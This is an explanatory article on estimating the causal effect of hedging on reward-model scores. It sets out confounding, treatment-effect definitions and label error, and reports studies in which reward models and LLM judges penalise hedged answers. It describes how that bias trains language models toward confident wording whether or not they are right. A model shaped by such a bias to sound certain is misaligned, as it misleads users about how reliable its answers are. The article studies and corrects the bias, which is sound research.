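# Does hedging cause lower ratings? Estimating the effect of one stylistic feature on reward-model scores, and how text embeddings can absorb it

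## What does it mean for hedging to cause a lower rating?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how well people would like the response. Developers use this number to train language models. Hedging is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I think", "probably" or "I'm not entirely sure". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who in 1973 described them as words that can make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. It also cites Fraser's later account, in which hedges let speakers show how committed they are to the truth of a statement.

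If hedged responses score lower than unhedged ones, the hedge itself may be the cause, so that deleting "I think" would raise the score. But a hard question can also make a language model both uncertain and wrong, which produces the hedge and the low score together, and then deleting the hedge would change nothing. Training on a score that rises whenever a hedge is deleted pushes a language model toward confident wording, whether or not its answers are right. There is no such push if the low scores come only from the hard questions. Distinguishing these cases requires causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same.

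### From human choices to a score

Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models outside this process, for example to pick the best of several candidate responses or to filter training data.

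The human data are usually comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, and the dataset records the choice. Some projects also ask annotators to rate single responses, say from 1 to 5, though Lambert reports that developers commonly train on the comparisons. The chosen response may be wrong, since the annotator has to pick one even when both are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which raises the suspicion that annotators penalize hedging.

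Most reward models are themselves language models with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, starts from a 72-billion-parameter language model, puts a linear predictor on its last hidden layer and trains it for a single pass over the human comparisons. The training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

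$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores so that the choices on record become as probable as possible. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 3.4 points means 97%.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a check on 378 prompts in which subtracting one offset per prompt never changed the order of the responses to a prompt. Training therefore determines how far apart the scores of two responses to the same prompt should be, but not whether a 7 on one prompt is better than a 4 on another. This is a reason to be careful with any average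 that compares hedged responses to some prompts with unhedged responses to others.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

The difference between the average scores of hedged and unhedged responses may not be the effect of hedging, because the responses may differ in other ways too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this comparison the naive method and illustrate the problem with sentiment. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, the comparison measures the effect of typos along with that of sentiment. The difference can then be large even if the reward model ignores sentiment.

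For hedging, question difficulty can have the same role as the typos in the earlier example. Suppose we have 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard, with one scored response each. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is the same whether the scores come from a reward model or human raters.

| Questions | Hedged responses | Unhedged responses | Hedged minus unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 100, mean score 7 | 400, mean score 8 | −1 |
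| 500 hard | 400, mean score 3 | 100, mean score 4 | −1 |
| All 1,000 | 500, mean score 3.8 | 500, mean score 7.2 | −3.4 |

Hedged responses score one point lower than unhedged ones on both easy and hard questions, yet the raw difference in average scores is 3.8 − 7.2 = −3.4. The other 2.4 points come from question difficulty. Only 20% of the hedged responses answer easy questions, compared with 80% of the unhedged ones, and responses to easy questions score four points higher whatever the wording. This contributes (0.2 − 0.8) × 4 = −2.4 to the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who took −3.4 for the effect of hedging would expect people to prefer the unhedged version of a response 97% of the time, when the right figure is 73%.

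The same mix of questions would produce a gap even if hedging had no effect. If hedged and unhedged responses both averaged 8 on easy questions and 4 on hard ones, the overall average would be 4.8 for hedged responses and 7.2 for unhedged ones, a raw difference of −2.4. The raw difference can even have the wrong sign. If hedging raised every score by one point, so that hedged responses averaged 9 on easy questions and 5 on hard ones, the raw difference would still be −1.4.

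Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox or the Yule–Simpson paradox, and it happens in real data. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses a medical study of kidney stones in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors used it on 77% of the large stones, which were harder to treat, and only 24% of the small ones.

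Hedges may also be more common in difficult cases. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, and coded every answer for correctness and hedging. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports larger differences. Its system built on the language model Qwen was right 79.9% of the time when it used words like "certainly", 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". Accuracy fell in the same order for a version built on Llama.

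These figures concern correctness and neither set includes preference ratings, but they give a sense of scale. Suppose right answers outscore wrong ones by four points, the same gap as between easy and hard questions in the table. The difference in error rates that Sadi and colleagues found would then lower the hedged average by about 0.95 points (0.238 × 4), even if raters didn't mind hedging. That is well below the 2.4 points in the invented example, where the imbalance is deliberately large, but it is about as large as the effect the example is meant to recover.

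### The causal vocabulary

Causal inference has exact terms for what the table shows informally. The feature whose effect one wants to know is the *treatment*, T, here with T = 1 for a hedged response and T = 0 for an unhedged one. Each response has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the score it would receive if hedged, and Y(0), the score it would receive if not. The effect of hedging on that one response is Y(1) − Y(0). The *average treatment effect* (ATE) is the mean of this difference over all responses:

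$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

Reber and colleagues use this quantity to define what a reward model responds to. They require the two versions of a response to match in everything, including topic and writing style, except the feature under study. This condition is hard for text to meet, and competing ways of making it precise lead to different effects.

In ordinary data each response is either hedged or not, so one of its two potential outcomes is always missing. An average over the available scores can stand in for the missing ones only if hedged and unhedged responses are otherwise comparable. In the table they are not, because difficulty is a *confounder*: a property that goes with hedging and also affects the score. The remedy is *adjustment*, which means comparing hedged and unhedged responses that are alike in the confounders. Write X for difficulty. Adjustment takes the hedged-minus-unhedged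 difference at each level of X and weights it by how common that level is in the whole dataset:

$$0.5 \times (7 - 8) + 0.5 \times (3 - 4) = -1$$

The raw comparison uses the same four means and weights them differently:

$$(0.2 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 3) - (0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 4) = 3.8 - 7.2 = -3.4$$

In this example, the average scores for hedged and unhedged responses are computed over different mixes of questions. Adjustment uses the same mix for both, and gives an estimated average score of 5 if every response were hedged and 6 if none were.

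The −1 is a causal effect only if we assume *ignorability*, meaning that once we adjust for X, nothing else affects both hedging and the score. Formally, Y(0) and Y(1) are each independent of T given X. Among the easy questions, for example, the 100 hedged responses must not differ from the 400 unhedged ones in some other way that affects the score. No test on the data can confirm this assumption, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* stresses, because it concerns potential outcomes that nobody has observed. We have to argue for it from what we know about how the responses and ratings were produced.

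Adjusting for question difficulty may not be enough in preference data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a case in which the people who rate the responses also write the prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than lay users do. The rater's expertise then affects both the response and its rating, even among questions of equal difficulty. The same could happen with hedging if experts' questions draw more cautious answers and experts are also more forgiving of caution. A comparison within difficulty levels would then make hedging look less harmful than it is.

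Adjustment also requires both hedged and unhedged responses to compare at each value of the adjustment variables. The *propensity score* is the probability that a response is hedged, given those variables. In the example it is 100/500 = 0.2 for easy questions and 400/500 = 0.8 for hard ones. *Overlap* is the assumption that every propensity score lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the language model had hedged all 500 hard answers, the propensity score there would be 1, the cell with the mean of 4 would be empty, and the data would not show how unhedged answers to hard questions are rated.

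Real logs rarely label each question as easy or hard, and difficulty is only one of many properties that might matter. Analysts therefore often use an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that a language model computes from a text and that summarises its content and style. Reward models already produce such vectors. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the score is a weighted sum of the entries of one of them, taken at the last word or symbol of the response. With embeddings, analysts can compare responses that are alike in many respects without having to list those respects. But hedging is part of a text's style, so the vector may also encode the hedge, which can undermine overlap.

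### Querying a scorer and reading a log

A reward model is a function that anyone with access can run on any text, so we can compute the missing potential outcome. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to score two versions of the same answer, one beginning "The answer is…" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". The difference between the two scores is the effect of that edit on that response, and the mean difference over many questions is the edit's average effect.

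For the 1,000 responses above, we would write an unhedged version of each of the 500 hedged responses and a hedged version of each of the 500 unhedged ones, score the new texts, and take the difference in scores within each pair. Both versions answer the same question, so its difficulty cancels out, as does any offset that the reward model attaches to the prompt. We therefore don't need to know which questions are hard. The remaining concern is that the edit may change more than the hedging. Reber and colleagues found that language models told to change only one attribute of a text tend to correct typos too.

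A logged human rating exists only for the text the rater saw, so an edited version of that text has no rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two responses shown as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. In principle, each rater would make some choice for every pair of responses that could have appeared, but the log records only the choice for the pair that did.

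Asking the same rater to score the edited version does not quite supply the missing rating either. Ding's textbook gives the example of a person who had a headache yesterday without aspirin and has none today after taking it. This does not reveal both potential outcomes, because the person yesterday and the person today count as separate units. Similarly, a rater who has already read the hedged answer still has it in mind when reading the unhedged one, whereas a reward model with fixed parameters carries nothing over from one query to the next.

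To estimate the effect on human ratings, an analyst can run a new experiment or adjust existing ratings. An experiment randomly assigns raters to see the hedged or the unhedged version, so hedging is related to difficulty, expertise and other factors only by chance, and the raw difference in ratings is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation across a representative population as the gold standard, but it is expensive. Lambert puts the cost of serious preference-data collection in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, though a study of one feature would need far less. Existing ratings cost nothing extra, but estimates based on them depend on ignorability and overlap.

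Using a reward model in place of the human raters does not necessarily solve the problem. The model is trained to predict the raters' choices, but a hedge can affect its scores for reasons that played no part in those choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that when a large share of the preferred responses have a feature in common, such as a polite tone, Bradley–Terry training may raise the weight of that feature everywhere, even where it is irrelevant. Suppose annotators reject hedged answers only because those answers are so often wrong. The reward model may still learn to subtract a point for the hedge itself. An editing experiment would then correctly find an effect of −1 on the model's scores, even though the annotators never minded the hedging.

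## Which effect of hedging is being measured?

In the invented example, a hedge lowers every score by one point. If the effect varies from response to response, "the effect of hedging" can refer to several numbers, some with opposite signs. The estimate also depends on how much of the text is allowed to change along with the hedge, and on what the analyst counts as a hedge.

### Hedged responses, unhedged responses, or all of them

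Fein and colleagues propose a ranking that a reward model should follow on questions it can handle: unhedged right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and unhedged wrong answers. Under this ranking, adding a hedge lowers the score of a right answer and raises the score of a wrong one. The average effect of hedging on the model's scores therefore depends on the proportion of answers that are wrong.

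The *average treatment effect on the treated* (ATT) is the mean effect over the responses that are hedged. The *average treatment effect on the untreated* (ATU) is the mean over those that are not:

$$\text{ATT} = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1], \qquad \text{ATU} = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 0]$$

The ATE is the average of the ATT and the ATU, weighted by the shares of hedged and unhedged responses. Suppose a hedge lowers a right answer's score by one point and raises a wrong answer's score by one point. With the error rates from Sadi and colleagues (64.0% for hedged answers, 40.2% for unhedged ones), the existing hedges raise scores by 0.28 points on average (ATT = 0.640 − 0.360 = +0.28), while adding hedges to the other answers would lower their scores by 0.20 points on average (ATU = 0.402 − 0.598 = −0.20). The same figures imply that the models hedged about 17% of all answers, which makes the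 ATE −0.11.

A developer thinking of deleting hedges from existing responses needs the ATT, with its sign reversed. A developer who wants a language model to hedge more often needs the ATU. Reber and colleagues estimated all three quantities for attributes such as helpfulness and length. They report that the three can differ substantially, and they see no reason to expect agreement in general.

### Hedging alone, or with what usually comes with it

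Hedged responses tend to differ from unhedged ones in other ways, and an analyst has to decide whether those differences count as part of the effect. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, split a text X into the attribute of interest, a(X), and everything else, aᶜ(X). Here a(X) is 1 for a hedged text and 0 for an unhedged one. Their *natural effect* is the average reaction to hedged texts minus the average reaction to unhedged texts, so it includes the effect of whatever else normally differs between them.

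If the question counts as part of the text, the natural effect in the table of 1,000 responses is the raw difference, −3.4. This is the causal effect of giving the scorer a typical hedged text in place of a typical unhedged one. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) describes a similar quantity as the effect of exposure to *documents* with a feature. One can estimate it by assigning readers at random to existing documents of each kind and comparing the means. The result does not show what would happen if someone deleted only the hedge.

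For that, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define the *isolated effect*:

$$\tau^* = E_{Y(\cdot) \sim \mathcal{G}}\Big[E_{a^c(X)^* \sim P^*}\big[Y(a(X)=1,\, a^c(X)^*) - Y(a(X)=0,\, a^c(X)^*)\big]\Big]$$

The outer average is over readers drawn from a population G. The inner average is over the rest of the text, drawn from the same distribution P\* with and without the hedge. When P\* is the dataset's own mix of questions, the isolated effect in the table is −1. Setting P\* to the mix among hedged texts only gives an isolated version of the ATT.

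The same three researchers have argued for both quantities. In 2023 they preferred the natural effect because some attributes nearly always occur together. Optimism usually comes with positive emotion, for example, and it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without positive emotion would mean. Their 2025 paper argues for the other quantity. Machine-written texts with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, and a combined effect does not show which of the two to fix.

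The isolated effect of hedging is easy to interpret when the hedge is a phrase like "I think", which can be removed from most sentences without damaging them. But a long answer that weighs two possibilities and explains what it would take to decide between them is uncertain throughout, so an unhedged version with everything else unchanged would hardly make sense.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, deal with such mixed passages by dividing the text into three parts. With T for the treatment and Z for the writer's other properties, such as topic, the parts are:

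- X_T, which depends only on the treatment;
- X_Z, which depends only on the other properties;
- X_{T∧Z}, which depends on both.

Suppose someone asks about a headache. The words "I think" belong to X_T and the medical vocabulary to X_Z. The advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week belongs to X_{T∧Z}, if only a hedged answer would include it and only a medical question would call for it. Gui and Veitch's *controlled direct effect* (CDE) keeps the last two parts as they are in hedged texts and changes only the first:

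$$\text{CDE} = E_{X_{T \wedge Z},\, X_Z \mid T=1}\Big[E[Y \mid X_{T \wedge Z}, X_Z, do(T=1)] - E[Y \mid X_{T \wedge Z}, X_Z, do(T=0)]\Big]$$

The notation do(T = 1) means that someone intervenes to make the text hedged, rather than observing text that is already hedged. In the headache example, both versions keep the advice about the doctor, and only one has "I think". If raters value the advice and dislike "I think", the CDE is negative even though hedged medical answers as a whole may get higher ratings. Gui and Veitch acknowledge that other definitions are possible, but they chose this one partly because one can identify it from logged data under reasonable assumptions, and they built an estimator for it.

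Whether the isolated effect agrees with the CDE here depends on what a(X) counts as a hedge. If only "I think" counts, the advice to see a doctor is part of the rest of the text, and both effects hold it fixed. If "see a doctor" also counts, the isolated effect includes the advice, while the CDE still holds it fixed.

### Turning hedging into a variable

Egami, Fong and Grimmer (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, argue that nearly all causal inferences from text depend on a rule that maps the text to a measured variable. Two analysts who use different rules for measuring hedging can therefore estimate different effects from the same responses without either making a mistake.

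The simplest rule is a word list. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models that write captions, uses one that includes "not entirely sure", "hard to tell" and "difficult to say". Each hedge beyond a free allowance multiplies the training reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges reduce it to about 61%. A list like this is easy to check, but it leaves out every hedge its compilers didn't think of. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, describe word lists as high in precision and low in recall. The listed words usually express the property, but many texts express it in other ways.

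Precision can also be a problem when detecting hedges. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted words and phrases that mark certainty or uncertainty in four datasets used to train language models to follow instructions. In three of the four, most of the markers were neutral or ambiguous. They also had to subtract negated forms and matches inside other markers, such as "possible" in "impossible".

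Raw hedge counts also rise with length. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that, across 1,000 preference pairs, chosen responses averaged 6.05 hedge words and rejected ones 4.43, or 37% more in the chosen responses. But the chosen responses were also longer, averaging 138.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 107.2. Per 100 tokens, they had only 6% more hedge words (4.4 against 4.1).

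A ratio avoids most of this dependence on length. Neubrander and colleagues studied consumer complaints about financial companies and measured the ratio of hedges to truth intensifiers, which are words such as "really" that stress a claim. They labeled the quarter of complaints with the highest ratios as hedged and the quarter with the lowest as unhedged, and dropped the middle half. This contrasts hedged writing with emphatic writing, so a plain statement may belong to neither group. Removing a "really" can also move a complaint toward the hedged group, even if no hedge is added. The difference between plain and emphatic statements matters for reward models because Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that these models score plain statements higher.

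A classifier trained to label texts as hedged or not can catch hedges missing from a word list. Pryzant and colleagues train a classifier on labels from a word list, then relabel a text as treated if the list missed it but the classifier gives it a probability of treatment above 0.5. The risk is that the classifier learns features that often occur with hedging. If hedged training examples are mostly about medicine, it may label plain medical answers as hedged, and the treatment label would then partly reflect topic, a confounder.

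In an editing experiment, the edit defines the treatment. Fein and colleagues add a fixed prefix, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", so it is clear which version is hedged. But their result covers only this one rather heavy phrase, which contains two hedges, adds seven words and always comes at the start.

Having a language model rewrite the response allows more natural and varied hedges, but the wording of the instruction then determines the treatment. "Sound less certain" and "say what you don't know" call for different changes. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until the intended attribute changes. They also warn that some texts have no clear value of the attribute. When instructed to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, their rewriting model produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly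 square". Hedging a poem or a clarifying question could produce similarly odd results.

### When the label and the reader disagree

All these rules produce a label, but human raters react to what they perceive. Pryzant and colleagues distinguish the writer's intention to use a property, the reader's perception of it, and the *proxy label* an analyst gets from a word list or classifier. To estimate the effect of telling writers to use the property, they assume that readers perceive what writers intend. Gui and Veitch make the same assumption. Neubrander and colleagues assume that the document's label matches the reader's perception. They consider this natural when specific words define the treatment, because readers can be expected to recognise those words.

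Readers can recognise the same hedge but perceive different degrees of uncertainty, or none. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite. Someone can write "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" without having any doubt, and a reader may well understand that. A rater who skims a long answer may not notice the "might".

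Pryzant and colleagues show how such mismatches affect an estimate. Let ε₀ be the share of responses labelled hedged that readers perceive as unhedged, and ε₁ the share labelled unhedged that they perceive as hedged. If the analysis adjusts correctly for the rest of the text and these shares are the same everywhere, the estimate equals the effect of perceived hedging multiplied by 1 − ε₀ − ε₁. With error rates of 10% and 20%, a true effect of −1 would be estimated as −0.7. In their simulations with Amazon reviews, estimates could become unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate.

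The theorem guarantees the right sign only if the labels are better than chance and the effect has the same sign in every kind of text. The second condition may well fail for hedging. Suppose half the answers are right and lose 1 point when readers perceive a hedge, while the other half are wrong and gain 1.2. The true average effect is +0.1. If the labels are perfect for right answers but ε₀ + ε₁ is 0.4 for wrong ones, the estimate is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 = −0.14.

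Inserting a particular phrase has a well-defined effect on a reward model's score, without any assumption about perception, because the phrase is part of the input. Describing the result as a penalty for expressing uncertainty in general requires that assumption.

### What should stay fixed in one answer?

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a language model answers, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The hedged version is "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital of Australia is Canberra." The difficulty of the question and the correctness of the answer were settled before anyone added the hedge. Both are confounders and must be held fixed. Other properties, called *mediators*, change because of the hedge and then affect the rating. Their contribution is part of the effect unless the research question excludes it.

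Length is the most obvious one, since the hedged version is seven words longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) treats length as an unwanted mediator in a benchmark where a language model judges pairs of answers. Prompting one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Fitting a regression with a term for the difference in length, then setting that term to zero, narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. For the Canberra answer, one could instead compare the hedged version with a padded one that begins "To answer the question you just asked". Both additions have seven words, so the difference in score excludes any reward or penalty for length alone.

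Hedging can change how correct an answer seems without changing whether it is correct. A rater who doesn't know Australia's capital may take "I'm not entirely sure" as a sign that Canberra is wrong. If apparent correctness is held fixed, the measured effect excludes the rating loss from that doubt and is closer to a reaction to the tone. This prefix doesn't change informativeness, but a freer rewrite might add that people often mistake Sydney for the capital. That remark depends on both the hedging and the topic, so measuring the CDE would mean including it in both versions.

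To see how much these choices matter, suppose that the freer rewrite changes the rating by −0.4 through its tone, −0.9 through apparent correctness, +0.3 through length and +1.2 through the extra information, and that these effects add up.

| What stays fixed | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Question and actual correctness only | +0.2 |
| Also informativeness | −1.0 |
| Also length | −1.3 |
| Also apparent correctness | −0.4 |

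The −1.0 is the right figure for judging whether deleting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" would raise the rating, because the deletion makes the answer shorter and more confident but removes no facts about Australia. The +0.2 is the right figure for a language model that adds useful context whenever it hedges, and the −0.4 is the right figure for a study of whether raters dislike a tentative tone.

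In logged responses, length can be both a confounder and a mediator. Hard questions may draw long answers with many hedges, and each hedge adds words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty on length removes hedging too, and proposes examining how scores vary with expressed confidence among responses to the same prompt, while controlling for length. Controlling for total word count also removes any effect the hedge has on the score by making the response longer. To keep that effect, an analyst can control for the word count without the hedges. Correctness needs similar care, because a rater's own judgement of it may already reflect the hedge. An answer key avoids this problem by recording only whether an answer such as "Canberra" is right.

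## What happens to reward-model scores when a hedge is added?

In most published tests on text, adding a hedge lowers a response's score, usually whether the answer is right or wrong. The size of the drop varies with the reward model and the wording. Results from late 2026 on image descriptions suggest the opposite, but those experiments differ from the earlier ones in several respects.

### From bare phrases to stated confidence

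Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses in three styles. The mean score was 4.03 for plain responses, 0.82 for responses with a strengthener (wording that expresses certainty), and −1.86 for responses with a weakener (their term for a hedge).

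On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged responses means the plain one is preferred 99.7% of the time. But strengtheners, which express no doubt, also lower scores by 3.2 points, so more than half of the gap may come from adding any marker. The other 2.7 points are the difference between strengtheners and weakeners. Zhou and colleagues describe the responses as consisting of just the marker, such as "I think it's", with no capital city after it. Scores for such fragments may not generalize to complete answers.

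Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested complete answers in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using stated confidence instead of hedges. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and ended each response with a line such as "Confidence: 2". Low ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 3, and high ratings ran from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently scored the same response higher with a high rating than with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better response had the low rating and the worse one had the high rating, the models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did without the ratings.

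The two versions of a response differ only in a number, so neither length nor position can explain the result. However, people don't hedge by writing "Confidence: 2" at the end of instructions for cleaning a car, and that label is closer to a warning than "I think" is.

### The same prefix on right and wrong answers

Fein and colleagues combined complete answers with a hedge in words. They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The test questions, about 27,000 in all, came from four benchmarks:

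- PlausibleQA, which has factual questions with plausible wrong answers;
- BigBench, a mixture of reasoning tasks;
- GSM8K-MC, which has school mathematics problems;
- MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects.

Each answer, right or wrong, appeared with and without the prefix "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The table gives simple averages over the four benchmarks. Under the ranking Fein and colleagues propose, both percentages in each row should be above 50%. "Accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one.

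| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer outscores the same answer without the hedge | Hedged right answer outscores direct wrong answer | Fall in accuracy when only the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

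In every average, the hedged version of a wrong answer scored higher than the direct version far less than 50% of the time. Of the twenty combinations of model and benchmark, only the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA scored the hedged version higher more often than not (62.6%). Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a right answer with a seven-word hedge above a direct wrong answer only 26.5% of the time.

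The hedge lowers most scores for both right and wrong answers, so a different mix of the two is unlikely to reverse the sign of the average effect.

These figures measure how often a hedge lowers a score, not by how much, so none of them is an average treatment effect. The fall in accuracy also depends on how far apart a model already scores right and wrong answers. For example, a one-point penalty reverses the order when right answers lead by half a point, but not when they lead by two.

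The OpenAssistant model's small fall in accuracy could be misleading, because its figures imply an accuracy of about 50% without any hedges, which is no better than guessing. A more direct test compares the hedged and direct versions of the same right answer, on questions where the model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. The OpenAssistant model scored the direct version higher in 64% to 79% of these cases, depending on the benchmark, and the Skywork models did so in 91% to 100%. By this measure too, hedges in complete answers affect the OpenAssistant model least, so much of its 5.89-point gap on bare phrases probably came from scoring the phrases on their own.

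### A direction for hedging

Fein and colleagues also looked for hedging in the internal vector, h, from which each reward model computes its score. They averaged the vectors of hedged examples and of direct examples, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one:

$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{direct}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{direct}} \rVert}$$

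Both groups contain the same questions and answers, so topic and correctness cancel out. The remaining direction, p, is the average change that the prefix makes to the vector. To remove it, they subtracted from each vector its component along p, and computed the score from what was left:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^{\top} h)\, p$$

This procedure requires no retraining. If the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, the procedure makes the prefix's average effect exactly zero on the examples used to find p, because the average change lies entirely along p. The informative results are therefore the ones on other questions. Fein and colleagues computed the directions from 500 to 1,172 examples per benchmark and tested them on the rest.

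The correction carried over well. With it, hedging the right answer changed accuracy by −1.8 to +3.6 points, depending on the model, compared with an average loss of 22.6 points without it. Hedged wrong answers outscored direct ones in 44% to 83% of pairs across the twenty combinations.

Without the average penalty, the remaining effect of the hedge depended on whether the model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. When it had, it still scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one in 56% to 77% of pairs. When it had not, the figure was usually below 50%, with two exceptions, both on the mathematics problems. The scores apparently contained some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a nearly uniform penalty had masked it.

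Fein and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell hedged from direct examples using only these vectors. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hedged example above a random direct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.81 for the OpenAssistant model to 1.00 for two of the others. After they removed a single direction from the vectors, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. A linear classifier can therefore detect hedging from a reward model's internal vector, but nearly all the information it uses lies along one direction. A more flexible classifier might still detect hedging after that direction is removed.

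Some of this is unavoidable because the score is a function of the vector, so a hedge that changes the score must also change the vector. An analyst who uses such a vector to describe "the rest of the text" is likely to include the hedge too.

To test whether the direction represents only this one phrase, Fein and colleagues applied the correction to RewardBench 2, whose responses had no added prefix, and collected 257 cases in which it changed which response ranked first. They had the language model GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The direction generalises to other expressions of uncertainty, but the difference is less than one point.

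The hedging direction may also represent more than hedging. In Skywork-Llama-8B, removing it cut the average score gap between better and worse responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy stayed at about 89%. Differences in hedging are unlikely to explain three quarters of that gap. More plausibly, the prefix moves the vector in roughly the same direction as a drop in general quality does. The gap changed much less in the other models, and it grew slightly in the AllenAI model.

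### Is it the doubt or the extra words?

The prefix nearly triples the length of an answer such as "The answer is Canberra", and length can affect these scores. Fein and colleagues also had a language model expand correct solutions to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, about the same proportional increase. The four newer models became 7.5 to 25 points worse at choosing the right answer over a wrong one, while the OpenAssistant model improved by 34 points.

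Length is unlikely to explain most of the hedging penalty. If it did, the models that penalize long answers most should also penalize hedges most, but among the newer models the order is closer to the reverse. The AllenAI model lost the most accuracy from long answers (25 points) and the least from hedges (22.6), while Skywork-Llama-8B lost the least from long answers (7.5) and the second most from hedges (27.1). The results on confidence ratings are also evidence against length, because length hardly changed there. Comparing the hedge with neutral padding of the same length would be a more direct test.

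The effects of a hedge's position and wording are harder to assess with a single prefix. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) covers more variety, but it tests LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to evaluate answers, rather than reward models, which are trained on human choices. The study used the 20 hedges that language models produce most often. GPT-4o added them to existing answers, some at the start and some at the end, and human annotators corrected any that sounded unnatural.

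In one task, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and marked the response correct or incorrect. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers written by GPT-4, but only 73.7% after hedges were added. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while the larger Llama-3-70B's fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%, and it also accepted more wrong answers when they were hedged.

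In a second task, the judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. Hedging only the right response reduced the accuracy of all five judges, by 5.0 to 30.2 points. GPT-4-turbo lost 6.6 points, so the same judge can be lenient towards hedges when scoring single answers but still penalize them in comparisons. Hedging can also change which system looks better. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model won 58.6% of comparisons against a weaker one, but only 22.8% once the stronger model's responses contained hedges.

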